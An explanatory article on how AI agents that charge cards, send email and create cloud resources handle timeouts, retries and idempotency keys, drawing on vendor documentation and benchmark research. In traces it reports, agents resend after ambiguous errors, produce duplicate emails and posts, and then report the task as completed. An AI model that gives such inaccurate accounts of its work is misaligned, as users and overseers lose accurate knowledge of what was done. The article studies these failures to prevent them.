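# When AI agents make payments, send messages and create cloud resources: retries, duplicates and idempotency keys

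## How does a call to an outside service differ from an edit to a file?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop, together with the software that runs it. Agents were first widely used for programming, where a failed attempt usually does little harm and a wrong edit is easy to undo. They now also use outside services to charge cards, send email and start servers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported on December 2 that OpenAI's $20-a-month plan now includes Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can make purchases and send email through accounts the user lets them access.

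When a call to an outside service breaks off partway, the agent often cannot tell whether the call took effect, and retrying can repeat the action. Programmers of payment systems faced this problem long before agents did. Their main remedy is the idempotency key, an identifier the caller sends with a request so the service can recognise a repeat and not act on it again.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the steps for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular function with particular inputs. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the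 function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model therefore has no direct access to a file or a bank account, and its only information about the effect of a call is the text that the harness appends.

Some tools, such as one that runs a shell command, work on the user's own machine. Others reach an outside service through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests the service accepts from other programs. Most of these requests travel over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. An HTTP request names an address and a method, which specifies the kind of action the caller wants. GET retrieves data. POST submits data to the server and, according to MDN's *HTTP request methods*, often causes a change in state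 or side effects there.

The service returns a numeric status code. The payment company Stripe explains its codes in *Advanced error handling*. A 200 means everything worked, a 400 means the request was unacceptable (often because of a missing parameter), a 429 means too many requests arrived too quickly, and codes of 500 or above mean something went wrong on Stripe's side.

### Why trial and error works for code

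Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a project's failing tests. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If the tests still fail, it repeats the process. Wrong edits are a normal part of this, and the errors they produce help the agent make its next attempt.

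The method is safe when each try uses few resources, its effects stay on the machine, and version control (software such as Git that stores successive states of a project's files) can restore the earlier state.

Makers of coding agents have built these conditions into their products. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default with network access off and can write only inside the current project folder. The document recommends free editing only in folders under version control, and read-only mode elsewhere. Git's own directory stays read-only even when the rest of the folder is writable, which should keep a stray command from damaging the history a user would need for a rollback. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version.

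Coding is still not perfectly safe, since some test suites take hours and a shell command can delete a file that Git never recorded. But the larger gap is in protection for actions outside the machine. Anthropic says its snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases, APIs and deployments. Codex's sandbox is similarly limited. It applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and Bolin points out that tools from MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol) fall outside it and must enforce their own guardrails. A payment tool that a user attaches this way can therefore reach the network while the agent's shell cannot.

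That leaves the user's approval. Codex can ask before it calls an app tool that declares side effects, and it always asks when the tool declares itself destructive. Approval is a good defence against a charge that nobody wanted, but probably a weaker one against a duplicate of a charge the user did want, because the second request looks just like the first.

### Charging $49 for invoice 1042

Suppose a small business tells its agent to charge a customer $49 for invoice 1042 and email a receipt. The agent looks up the invoice, asks the payment company to create a charge, marks the invoice as paid and sends the email. The task is simple, but the conditions that protect the coding agent are missing at almost every step.

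Running a test suite ten times uses some computing time, but ten successful requests to charge a customer $49 cost them $490. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but ten receipts for one invoice will make the customer wonder how many times they have paid. If the agent starts a server, the cloud provider will typically bill for it for as long as it exists, even if nobody uses it.

Unlike an edit to a local file, a call to an outside service can have effects beyond the machine the agent runs on. A charge appears in the payment company's records and on the customer's card statement. An emailed receipt sits in a mailbox that the business does not control. A cloud server keeps running in the provider's data centre after the agent has finished and the laptop is shut.

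Version control can't undo any of these. Git can restore an earlier version of the script that made a charge, but the charge remains. A rollback can even make matters worse by erasing the agent's record of what it did. If the agent wrote "invoice 1042 charged" in a file and someone restores the folder to an earlier state, the note disappears, and an agent that starts over from that folder has no local sign that the customer has already paid. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) mentions AgentRewind, a research system that rewinds an agent's workspace and conversation but treats external calls as irreversible and replays them from a log.

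Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls from the company's public API. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. The percentage is a rough estimate, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and the researchers often could not tell whether an action was real or simulated. They also sampled individual calls, so a coding session with two hundred file edits counts far more than an agent that bills one customer in perhaps four calls. The data end in early 2026, months before OpenAI launched Dots.

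### Side effects and idempotence

A side effect is a change that a call makes in the world beyond returning an answer. Looking up invoice 1042 should have none. Web developers call such a read-only request "safe". According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a safe request should not trigger external effects, such as an order in an online shop.

For retries, whether repeating a call adds to its side effect matters more than whether the call has a side effect at all. An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times leaves the same result as carrying it out once. The word comes from mathematics, where a function *f* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*.

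In the invoice errand, reading the invoice is idempotent because it changes nothing. Marking the invoice as paid is also idempotent, because it sets a value, and setting it twice leaves the invoice in the same state as setting it once. Creating the charge is not idempotent. Each successful request adds another charge to the customer's card, so two successful requests add two charges.

Not all updates are safe to repeat. A programmer might record a payment that clears a $49 balance as either "set the balance to $0" or "subtract $49 from the balance", but only the first is idempotent.

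HTTP methods reflect this distinction. A draft standard from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, lists GET, PUT and DELETE among the idempotent methods, and POST and PATCH as the non-idempotent ones. MDN's *Idempotent* gives the example of a POST request that adds a row to a table, so sending it three times adds three rows. A request to make a charge, send an email or start a server also creates something new, so an API will usually use POST for it.

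An agent or its developer should not rely too heavily on these labels. Idempotence concerns the intended effect on the server, so the responses to repeated requests may differ. The first DELETE typically returns 200 and the next one 404, "not found", so an agent that repeats a deletion can get an error even though the first one succeeded. The labels are also only conventions, and MDN warns that nothing prevents a server from using a supposedly idempotent method for an operation that isn't.

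It is safer to look at what each operation does. Li had to do this for LIMBO, a set of six simulated services, modelled on real ones, for testing how agents handle failed calls. In LIMBO, sending an email is non-idempotent and irreversible. Opening a ticket, commenting on one and triggering a deployment are also non-idempotent. An "upsert", which inserts a database row or overwrites it if it already exists, is idempotent. Creating a charge is idempotent only if the caller supplies a key, which lets the billing service detect a repeat.

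### What remains after the call

This scheme does not cover a call's effect on rate limits. Most services limit how many requests a client may send in a given period, and reads commonly count towards the limit as well as writes. A call that changes no record can therefore still use up part of an allowance that other programs need. Once the allowance is gone, Stripe returns the code 429 and does not begin the operation. A 429 is one of the less worrying errors, because it confirms that nothing happened and the caller can try again later.

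| Effect | What remains after the call | Who bears it | Can anyone offset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | A payment on the customer's card and an entry in the payment company's records | The customer at first, then the business that has to put it right | Yes, with a refund, though the original charge stays on record |
| Message | A copy in the recipient's mailbox | The recipient, and the sender's reputation | Hardly; a correction adds a second message |
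| Created resource, such as a server | A running machine that adds to the bill until someone deletes it | The holder of the cloud account | In part; deletion stops further cost, but the account holder still owes for the time already used |
| Used-up rate limit | A smaller allowance, or none, until the limit resets | Every program that shares the limit | No; the caller can only wait |

Suppose the agent charges the customer twice for invoice 1042, notices, and refunds one of the charges, as in the first row. The customer has now paid $49 net, which is the right amount, so one could fairly ask whether the duplicate charge still counts as an error.

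Under Li's definition, a double charge is still a duplicate after one of the charges is refunded. For each effect that a task requires, *x* is the number of times the effect happened during the episode, including any later undone, and *ℓ* is the number still standing at the end. The task succeeds if *ℓ* reaches the required count and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. It succeeds *exactly once* if *x* also never exceeds the required count. If an invoice requires one charge and the agent charges twice, then refunds one, *ℓ* = 1 and *x* = 2, so the agent has completed the task but also produced a duplicate.

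One practical reason to count this way is that, between the second charge and the refund, the customer was short $49 they did not owe, which could have made another payment bounce. Somebody also had to notice the mistake before anyone could correct it. Counting this way also matters for research on agents. Li observes that earlier studies of how agents recover from failures scored only task success, so duplicates did not lower an agent's score. Under that scoring, an agent that charged every customer twice and refunded each second charge would get full marks.

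A shopkeeper who cares only whether the month's takings add up might still prefer *ℓ*, and Li's grader reports leftover duplicates separately. The choice makes no difference for the receipt, because an email can't be reversed the way a charge can be refunded, so any duplicate remains. To carry out its instruction exactly once, the agent has to make one charge of $49 and send one receipt, with no extra charge or email along the way.

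## Why can an agent not tell whether a timed-out call took effect?

An agent can't wait forever for an outside service to respond, so its harness sets a limit, say 30 seconds. If no response arrives by then, the harness stops waiting and reports a timeout to the model. The agent then knows only that no response arrived within 30 seconds.

The charge on invoice 1042 could time out in two common ways. The network might lose the request on its way to the payment company, so the customer pays nothing. Or the request might arrive and the company charge the card $49, but the network loses the acknowledgement, the reply that confirms the charge. The agent gets no reply in either case, but it should resend the request only in the first.

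AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* divides a single request and reply into eight steps. The client sends the request, the network delivers it, the server validates it and updates its records, the server sends a reply, the network delivers that, and the client validates the reply and updates its own records. Any step can fail independently. If a payment call fails in the first three steps, no charge is made, while a failure in the last four comes after the charge. The final two steps happen on the agent's own machine, so a harness that crashes while processing a valid confirmation can also leave the agent unsure whether the charge went through. AWS advises treating a timeout as a separate result, "UNKNOWN", that a program must handle differently from both success and failure.

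A refused connection is an exception because the client knows the server cannot have received the request. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* also treats retrying as safe after a total failure to connect, but says a connection that breaks midway leaves the outcome ambiguous.

### Five hidden states

Li sorts what may have happened to a request into five states, all hidden from the agent:

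- **Absent:** the service never carries out the request.
- **Committed:** the service has carried it out, whether or not the confirmation arrived.
- **Late:** the request is still in flight when the agent stops waiting, and the service carries it out afterwards.
- **Partial:** the service has carried out only part of it. In LIMBO, Li's set of simulated services, a batch of database rows can time out after the service has inserted the first half.
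- **Duplicated:** the service has carried out the request twice, although the agent sent it once.

The late state is easy to overlook because a timeout ends only the agent's wait, even though it looks like the end of the call. The request may still be in a queue, and the service may not have detected that the agent has stopped waiting.

Duplication is even harder to notice, because in LIMBO the agent receives an ordinary success response and has no reason to check. The repeat can happen below the level of the agent and its harness. *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016) distinguishes retries by a user or a client program from replays, where the network re-sends the packets that contain a request.

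Li calls two states *observation-equivalent* if the agent's evidence cannot separate them. Write *s* and *s′* for the two states, *o* for the response, and *P*(*o* | *s*) for the probability of that response in state *s*. The states are observation-equivalent for *o* if

*P*(*o* | *s*) = *P*(*o* | *s′*)

and every read the agent makes before the effect becomes visible returns the same result in both.

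An agent sees the same timeout whether the call never takes effect, takes effect late, or takes effect but the response is lost. Experience with a particular service might make one of these cases more plausible than another, but the timeout itself doesn't, because by Bayes' rule an observation that is equally likely in two cases leaves the odds between them unchanged.

An agent that can read the company's records may later be able to tell whether a timed-out charge took effect. If committed charges appear in the records immediately, a single check shows whether the charge has gone through. But while the request is still in flight, a charge that will go through late looks the same as one that never will.

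Li also checked that LIMBO's agents had no hidden clue about whether a timed-out write had gone through. In 136 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in that respect, the agent's first action after the timeout was the same 87% of the time. Two runs of an identical world agreed 82% of the time, so the agents were evidently not detecting the difference.

### What a response proves

A response is usually more informative than silence, but some errors settle much less than they appear to.

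| Response to a request | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connection refused | The service never received the request | Nothing |
| Timeout | No reply arrived in time | Whether the request took effect, or still will |
| 400, bad request | The service found the request unacceptable | Little, if the service rejected it before starting work |
| 409, conflict | The request clashed with another request or with the current state of a record | What happened to the other request |
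| 429, too many requests | On Stripe, the operation never began | Nothing |
| 500, server error | Something went wrong on the service's side | Whether the request took effect |
| 503, service unavailable | The service reported that it could not handle the request | Whether any work began, unless the service rules this out |

A 400 error is normally good evidence that nothing happened. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a request whose parameters fail validation never begins to execute. But Stripe can also return a 400 after execution has begun, so it tells developers to check that the original request did not succeed and is not still running before they send a corrected one as a new operation.

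An error also applies only to the request it answers. Suppose the agent's first request to charge the customer times out, and its second is rejected with a 429 (too many requests) error. The second request did nothing, but the first may still have charged the card. If the agent assumes the 429 applies to both requests, it could conclude that the customer has not paid and try a third time.

The meaning of a 409 depends on the service. On Stripe it can mean that another request with the same idempotency key is still executing, which shows that the original request arrived. The agent should wait and retry with the same key, because a new key can start a second operation. The IETF draft standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025) also recommends a conflict error in this situation. In LIMBO, however, a 409 in response to a refund request means that the charge already has a refund.

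The 500 error is probably the most misleading, because it looks like a plain report of failure. Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome as indeterminate, since the operation may have had side effects despite the error. They should look up the relevant object, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and use webhook events (notifications Stripe sends to the business's server) to work out what happened.

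A call that returns a 500 error may still take effect later, as a timed-out call may. When Stripe recovers from an incident, it tries to reconcile failed operations, and this can create objects after the caller has received the error.

In one of Li's traces, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to announce a software release by email. The simulated mail service sent the message but returned a 500 error. The agent took the error to mean the email had not been sent, so it immediately sent it again. This time it received a success response and reported the task as completed, although the recipients had received two copies.

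A 503 is stronger evidence that the call did not take effect, though how much stronger depends on the service. In LIMBO, it always means that the service did not execute the request. The HTTP standard, which parlov reproduces, defines it as a temporary inability to handle the request because of overload or maintenance. That definition describes the server's condition but does not guarantee that no work began. Stripe's list of codes groups 503 with 500, so an agent that has only this list should probably treat the two alike. The same group includes 504, which means that an intermediary timed out waiting for a server behind it.

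### How checking first can still charge the customer twice

An agent that accounts for all this will check whether the original call took effect before it retries. Suppose it does this for invoice 1042, after sending the original request without an idempotency key.

| Time | What the agent does or sees | What has happened at the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Sends a request to charge $49 | The request is in flight |
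| 12:00:30 | Gets a timeout | The request is still in flight |
| 12:00:40 | Lists the customer's charges and finds none | There is no charge yet |
| 12:00:45 | Sends the request again and gets a success response | The company makes one charge of $49 |
| 12:01:30 | Has moved on to the receipt, or finished | The company carries out the original request, making a second charge of $49 |

The customer has now paid $98. Each of the agent's steps was sensible, and the list of charges was accurate when the agent read it, but a list of existing charges can't rule out one that is still to come.

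Checking again right after the retry would not have helped, because at 12:00:50 the agent would have found exactly one charge, the intended result.

Li uses the 90-second delay for most late commits in LIMBO, and another trace follows nearly the same course. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a release announcement on a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, published again, listed the posts once more, opened a ticket and sent an email. It then reported the task as completed. The first post went up 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement appeared twice.

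### Reads that lag behind writes

Unlike the read-backs described so far, many reads do not show the current state of the service. A service that stores data in several places may record a charge in its main database immediately but copy it to a search index later. A read from that index is *eventually consistent*, meaning that it may miss a recent write at first but will eventually reflect it. A *strongly consistent* read always includes every completed write.

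Li represents the delay as a lag λ (lambda), so a read at time *t* shows only effects that happened before *t* − λ. In LIMBO, the list of a customer's charges has no lag, the Sent folder and the ticket search can be 2 minutes behind, and posts on one social platform can take 3 minutes to appear. Another platform has no listing, so an agent cannot check its posts there.

Real services have similar delays. According to Stripe's *Search*, new data normally becomes searchable in under a minute, but Stripe's *Search charges* says updates can be up to an hour behind during outages. Calls are also most likely to time out during outages, so the search may be least reliable when an agent most needs it. The search returns the same empty list whether the charge does not exist or has not yet reached the index.

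Stripe's *Testing use cases* therefore warns developers not to use search to verify recent changes. If an object is missing from the results, they should not repeat the request that created it, because that can create a duplicate. Stripe recommends retrieving the object by its ID or, if the ID is unknown, using the relevant list endpoint, which does not have the delay. After a timeout, the agent will often need the list endpoint, because the ID of a new charge normally comes in the response that never arrived.

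This advice does not apply to every vendor. At Chargebee, which sells billing software, list operations are eventually consistent. Chargebee's *Read consistency* warns that a new resource might not appear in a list immediately after the write, and recommends retrieving the individual resource instead. An agent that learned to trust lists on Stripe could therefore miss a new resource at Chargebee and create a duplicate.

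A lag and a late commit can also add up. Suppose the agent sends the receipt at 12:00:00 and gets a timeout at 12:00:30. It knows that the Sent folder can be 2 minutes behind, so it waits until 12:02:30, looks, finds nothing and sends the email again. But the mail service sent the original at 12:01:30, so it might not show up in the folder until 12:03:30. Like Li's agents, this agent counted the 2 minutes from the error. It should have counted from when the email went out, but it had no way to know that time.

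### Why checking cannot guarantee exactly once

Waiting longer would have avoided the duplicates in these examples, but Li proves that no routine of waiting and checking always works unless the agent knows a limit on how long a request can stay in flight.

The proof concerns a write that is not idempotent and accepts no idempotency key, such as sending an email in LIMBO. The write times out at time *t*₀, leaving two possible worlds: the *absent* world, where the service never carries out the request, and the *late* world, where it does so at *t*₀ + δ, where δ (delta) is the remaining delay. A *policy* is any rule for choosing the agent's next action based only on what the agent observes. The agent may wait, retry, and read any number of times.

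Li's Proposition 1 then reads, in slightly plainer words:

> If a policy is certain to complete the task within time *T* after the timeout in the absent world, it is certain to produce a duplicate in the late world whenever the delay δ exceeds *T* + λ.

The proof takes four steps:

1. In the absent world the original request will never have an effect, so the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. The policy must therefore do so by *t*₀ + *T*.
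2. In the late world, the original has not yet had any effect at that time, because δ is greater than *T*. Every read up to then returns the same result as in the absent world.
3. The policy depends only on what the agent observes. Since the observations are the same, the agent also sends the request again by *t*₀ + *T* in the late world.
4. At *t*₀ + δ the service carries out the original as well, which makes two effects.

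Li's condition is slightly stricter than necessary. The argument works for any δ greater than *T*, and a lag in the reads only makes it harder for the agent to tell whether the call took effect.

In the invoice example, *T* was 15 seconds, δ was 60 seconds and the list of charges had no lag. If the agent had waited 10 minutes before its final check, it would have found the charge and stopped. But that check would still have missed a request that landed 11 minutes after the timeout. Waiting longer protects against more delays, but never all of them.

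The proposition no longer applies if any of its assumptions is dropped. One assumption is that the agent must finish the task. An agent that never retries avoids the duplicate charges that retries can cause, but if the timed-out call did not take effect, the customer never pays.

The delay also has no known limit. If the service promised that every request either takes effect within a time Δ of the timeout or never does, the agent could wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ, read, and safely retry if the effect was missing. With Δ at 60 seconds, it would wait until just after 12:01:30 for the charge, and until just after 12:03:30 for an email with a 2-minute lag. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit, and none of the tools in LIMBO does.

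A third assumption is that reads show only effects that have already happened. A service could instead offer a lookup that reports whether a request is still pending or has ended for good. The last assumption is that the write accepts no idempotency key. If it accepted one, the agent could safely retry with the original key.

The proof relies on extreme cases and doesn't show how common late commits are, so I think its practical importance may be limited. If a service completes or drops 99.99% of its requests within a minute, an agent that waits two minutes before checking will almost never cause a duplicate this way, and many businesses would be happy with that.

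An agent rarely knows the success rate of the service it is calling, and a rate measured on an ordinary day may not hold during an outage.

### When is a retry justified?

If no amount of checking gives a guarantee, it helps to have a precise rule for when the evidence does permit a retry. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, propose one. Let *a* be the proposed retry, including its key if it has one. Let *o* be what the agent has observed, and *c* the contract, meaning what the service promises about its keys and lookups. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of all worlds consistent with both. The rule is:

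AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*): [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and". A retry is justified in either of two situations:

- The service guarantees that a repeat with this key will not create another effect. The key must belong to the same operation with the same contents, and the service must still remember it.
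- In every world that fits the evidence, the original attempt has ended for good (*terminal*) and has changed nothing (*effect-free*).

The second condition needs both parts because a late request has had no effect yet but may still be running, and a committed request has ended but did have an effect. The set *W* must also contain at least one world. An observation that contradicts the contract leaves *W* empty, and any statement about every member of an empty set is true, so without this requirement the agent would be allowed to retry.

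A 429 from Stripe on the first and only attempt meets the second condition, and so does a refused connection, but a timeout followed by an empty list does not.

Liu and colleagues use the rule to score models on four simulated software tasks, such as opening an issue or publishing a release. The model is told that a call timed out and that a lookup returned "not_found". Because the lookup is weak, three cases remain possible: the original call has failed permanently, it is still running and will take effect, or it has taken effect and the lookup is out of date. The model chooses one action, and the simulator works out the result in each case.

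| Action | Justified as a retry? | Original failed for good | Original still in flight | Original took effect, lookup out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 effect, resolved | 1 effect, resolved | 1 effect, resolved |
| Retry with a different key or none | No | 1 effect, resolved | 2 effects | 2 effects |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | Not a retry | 0 effects, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved |
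| Stop and report completion | Not a retry | 0 effects, wrongly reported as complete | 1 effect, resolved | 1 effect, resolved |

An unprotected retry gives the right result in one column, but it is still unjustified under the rule because the agent had no evidence that this column applied. The 12:00:45 retry of the invoice charge would have been just as unjustified if the original request had not taken effect and the customer had paid only once. This is a sensible way to judge an agent that will face the same evidence many times, because retrying without protection will eventually produce a duplicate.

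RetryBench gives the three worlds equal weight, but on a real service one of them might be far more common than the others, so the columns are not probabilities. Waiting also looks less useful in the table than it often is, because each test is a single decision and the model can't check again after it waits. On a real service, it might well find the charge if it checked again a few minutes later.

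The rule also forbids an agent from ever retrying after a timeout if the service offers no keys, no limit on delays and no lookup that can confirm a failure, unless the agent finds other proof that the original call can no longer take effect. Some work will then stay undone, and a business might reasonably prefer a small risk of a duplicate to many unpaid invoices. An agent that retries with the original key doesn't face this choice, because the retry leaves exactly one effect in all three worlds.

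## How does an idempotency key make a retry safe?

After a timeout, an agent can't tell what happened to its first request, but the service usually can. If every attempt at an operation has the same idempotency key, the service can look up that key in its records and determine whether any of the operation still needs to be done.

Suppose the agent attaches the key 7f3a to its request to charge $49 for invoice 1042. Real keys are longer, and Stripe suggests either a random identifier or one derived from an object such as a shopping cart.

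### What the server does with a key

Implementations differ, but a careful payment server goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the key and combines it with the identity of the account that sent it. Another business that happens to choose 7f3a then can't retrieve this one's response.
2. It looks for that combination in its store of keys.
3. If it finds nothing, it creates a record marked "in progress", which locks the key against other requests. The record includes a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum (a short value computed from the contents).
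4. If it finds a record, it compares the new request with the stored fingerprint. A request for $59 under the key of a $49 charge gets an error.
5. If the contents match but the record is still in progress, it returns a conflict error and the caller has to wait.
6. If the key was new, it charges the card, saves the response in the record and marks the record complete.
7. If the request matches a completed record, it returns the saved response and leaves the card alone.

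Steps 2 and 3 must happen as one indivisible operation. Suppose the original request is delayed in a queue and reaches the server a few milliseconds before the retry. If the server looks up both requests before recording either, it finds no record of them and charges the card twice.

Not every service has this lock. dzbuild, a small software vendor, warns in its documentation that it stores a response only after the first request has finished, so two simultaneous requests with the same key can both execute. Where the keys are stored also affects whether overlapping requests can both execute. In the Google developer forum thread *Agentic commerce integration using apigeex*, a user recommended keeping the keys in the cache of Apigee, Google's API gateway, but warned that this cache is eventually consistent, so it can't guarantee that an operation runs exactly once when retries overlap.

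### If the connection fails before, during or after the charge

Leach works through three points at which a call can fail. For invoice 1042 they look like this:

| When the connection fails | What the payment company has | What it does with a retry under 7f3a |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request arrives | No record of the key and no charge | Treats the key as new and charges $49 |
| While the server is working | A record in progress, and perhaps a charge | Returns a conflict while the work continues, or completes work that had stopped |
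| After the charge, before the response reaches the agent | A $49 charge and a saved response | Returns the saved response |

The customer should end up paying $49 in all three cases, and the agent does the same thing each time.

The middle row is the hardest case for the server. If only the connection drops, the server can finish the charge and save the response for the retry. But if the server crashes, it has to work out how far it got. Leach notes that if the database has rolled back every change, the server can safely start again, and that otherwise it must recover the state and continue from there. A rollback only covers the server's own database. If the server had already asked the customer's bank to approve the payment, then like the agent after a timeout, it doesn't know whether the request succeeded, and it needs a key or a lookup at the bank.

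The key also prevents the duplicate in the earlier example, where the original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The retry at 12:00:45 creates the charge and a record for 7f3a. When the server processes the original at 12:01:30, it finds the record and returns the saved response, although the agent is no longer waiting for it. The customer pays $49 once, and the agent doesn't have to check the list of charges or guess how long to wait.

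### Li's proof that keys are enough

Li turns this into a general result, Proposition 2. It assumes a service that meets three conditions:

- It carries out the operation behind each key at most once.
- It returns the original outcome when a caller repeats a key.
- If a batch breaks off partway, it resumes the batch where it stopped.

If an agent keeps resending a request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, then the effect happens exactly once, whichever of the five hidden states the first attempt was in.

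Let *x* again be the number of times the effect happens. Every copy of the request has the same key, including a copy still in transit and one that the network delivers twice, so *x* ≤ 1. The acknowledgement shows that the service has carried out the operation, so *x* ≥ 1. Therefore *x* = 1.

The condition about batches covers requests that are only partly completed. If a request to insert ten rows times out after five, starting over would duplicate the first five, and returning the same failure again would leave the last five missing. The service therefore has to resume at row six.

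The key has to be on the first attempt because, in the duplicated state, the agent sees only a success and never retries, so it has no later chance to add one.

Li also tested how much keys help in practice, using a version of LIMBO where every write accepted a key. Agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. The proof doesn't cover either case, because the copies don't share a key.

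The proposition also depends on the service keeping every key forever and on an acknowledgement eventually arriving, and neither is certain on real services.

### Stripe's two versions

Stripe's API has two parts, version 1 and version 2, with different endpoints and different rules for idempotency keys. Stripe's *API v2 overview* places most of the existing API, including the endpoint for charges, in version 1, so the agent can't choose version 2's rules for invoice 1042.

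| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that accept a key | POST | POST and DELETE |
| How long a key works | At least 24 hours, after which Stripe may remove it | 30 days |
| Repeat after a success | Returns the saved response | Makes no new changes and returns an updated response |
| Repeat after a failure during execution | Returns the saved error, even a 500 | Runs the failed work again where possible and returns the new response |
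| If a repeat can no longer succeed | Returns the saved error | Returns an error that explains why |

A version 1 replay returns the original response, even if someone has refunded the charge an hour later. An agent that needs the current state should retrieve the charge instead of repeating the request.

Version 1 saves a result only once execution has begun. If Stripe rejects a request because of a rate limit or an invalid parameter, it saves nothing, so a later attempt with the same key doesn't automatically get the same error. Version 1 also returns an error if a repeat's parameters differ from the original's. Stripe's conditions for a version 2 replay are the same key, API, and account or sandbox, and no more than 30 days between the requests. Matching parameters are not among them, so a developer shouldn't count on version 2 to catch a changed amount.

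If a version 2 request has no key, Stripe generates one. This probably doesn't help an agent whose call times out, because the agent doesn't know the generated key and can't include it in the retry.

Version 2's lists are eventually consistent by default, whereas version 1's top-level lists are immediately consistent. The advice to check a list rather than the search index after a timeout is therefore safer to follow in version 1.

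### Why a saved 500 invites a second charge

Suppose Stripe charges the customer's card for invoice 1042, then hits an internal error and returns a 500 to the agent. Stripe saves that 500 under the idempotency key.

| Attempt | Key | Response | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7f3a | 500 | $49 |
| 2 | 7f3a | 500, replayed | $49 |
| 3 | 7f3a | 500, replayed | $49 |
| 4 | b91c | 200 | $98 |

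The first three attempts look to the agent like an outage that won't end. The agent may identify the key as a possible cause, and in a sense it is the cause, because Stripe will return the same response to every request with 7f3a for as long as it keeps the key. A new key works at once, but only because Stripe treats the request as a separate operation and makes a second charge.

Retrying with a new key would have been harmless if the first attempt had failed before charging the card, but the 500 error doesn't show whether the card was charged. Stripe therefore tells developers not to use a new key until they know the outcome of the original request.

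Stripe adds the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true` to a replayed response, which shows that the 500 is an old response and that further retries with the same key are pointless. But if the harness passes on only the status code and the body, the model doesn't receive the header.

Checking for the charge helps, but finding none may not be conclusive, because Stripe's repairs after an incident can still create it. Even if they do, the saved 500 response doesn't change. Stripe recommends including a local identifier, such as the invoice number, in the metadata of each new object, which lets the business recognise a charge it first learns about through a webhook.

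Saving the 500 response is still the cautious choice, because running the operation again is safe only if the server can tell which parts it had already completed, and version 2 guarantees this only where possible. In the terms of Li's proof, version 1 keeps *x* ≤ 1 for each key, but the acknowledgement that would establish *x* ≥ 1 may never arrive.

### Changed requests and requests still running

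A model generates the inputs again for each tool call, so its retry may differ slightly from the original. The first request might describe the payment as "Invoice 1042" and the second as "Payment for invoice 1042". A service that compares every parameter will reject the second request. dzbuild compares the request body byte for byte, so it would reject a retry that merely listed the same fields in a different order.

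The rejection protects the customer from a second charge. But the agent again has an error that a new key would seem to fix. It should instead resend the original request unchanged, which is easiest if the software has kept a copy.

A deliberate change to the request, such as correcting the amount from $49 to $59, needs a new key. Before sending the new request, the agent must establish that the $49 charge didn't go through and won't later.

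Vendors don't all use the same status codes for a changed request and one that is still running. The IETF draft recommends 409 for a request that is still running and 422 for one whose contents have changed. Adyen's *API idempotency* (2026) lists either 409 or 422 for a request still in progress, along with Adyen's own error code 704. An agent that follows the draft could take Adyen's 422 to mean that it changed the request, when it only needs to wait.

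### Retries after the key has expired

A service can't tell a retry from a new request once it has forgotten the key. How long it remembers varies enormously between vendors:

| Vendor | How long a key works |
|---|---|
| Nuvei | 15 minutes |
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours |
| Squarespace | At least 48 hours after successful use |
| Adyen | At least 7 days after first submission |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days |

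Nuvei, a payment company, says it will process a request again if the key has expired, which can create a new payment. Squarespace, which hosts websites and online shops, guarantees its keys for 48 hours and recycles them at an unspecified time after that.

Fifteen minutes is long enough for a program that retries a few times and gives up, but too short for an agent that waits an hour for its user's approval. An automatic retry can also miss the window. Leach recommends exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failure. A client that waits one second before its first retry and doubles the wait each time makes its tenth retry about 17 minutes after the original request. If the original request charged the card but an outage blocked the response and the first nine retries, the tenth retry charges the card again.

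Once a key expires, it also stops protecting against late commits. Suppose the original request gets stuck, the agent's retry succeeds under the same key, and the original arrives 20 minutes later. At Nuvei, the key would have expired by then, and the customer could pay twice even though the agent retried correctly. In LIMBO's hardest timeout setting, requests take effect between 40 seconds and 2 hours after the agent sends them, with a median of about 9 minutes. About 40% of delays in that distribution would be longer than 15 minutes. Li chose those delays to test agents, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens at a real payment company.

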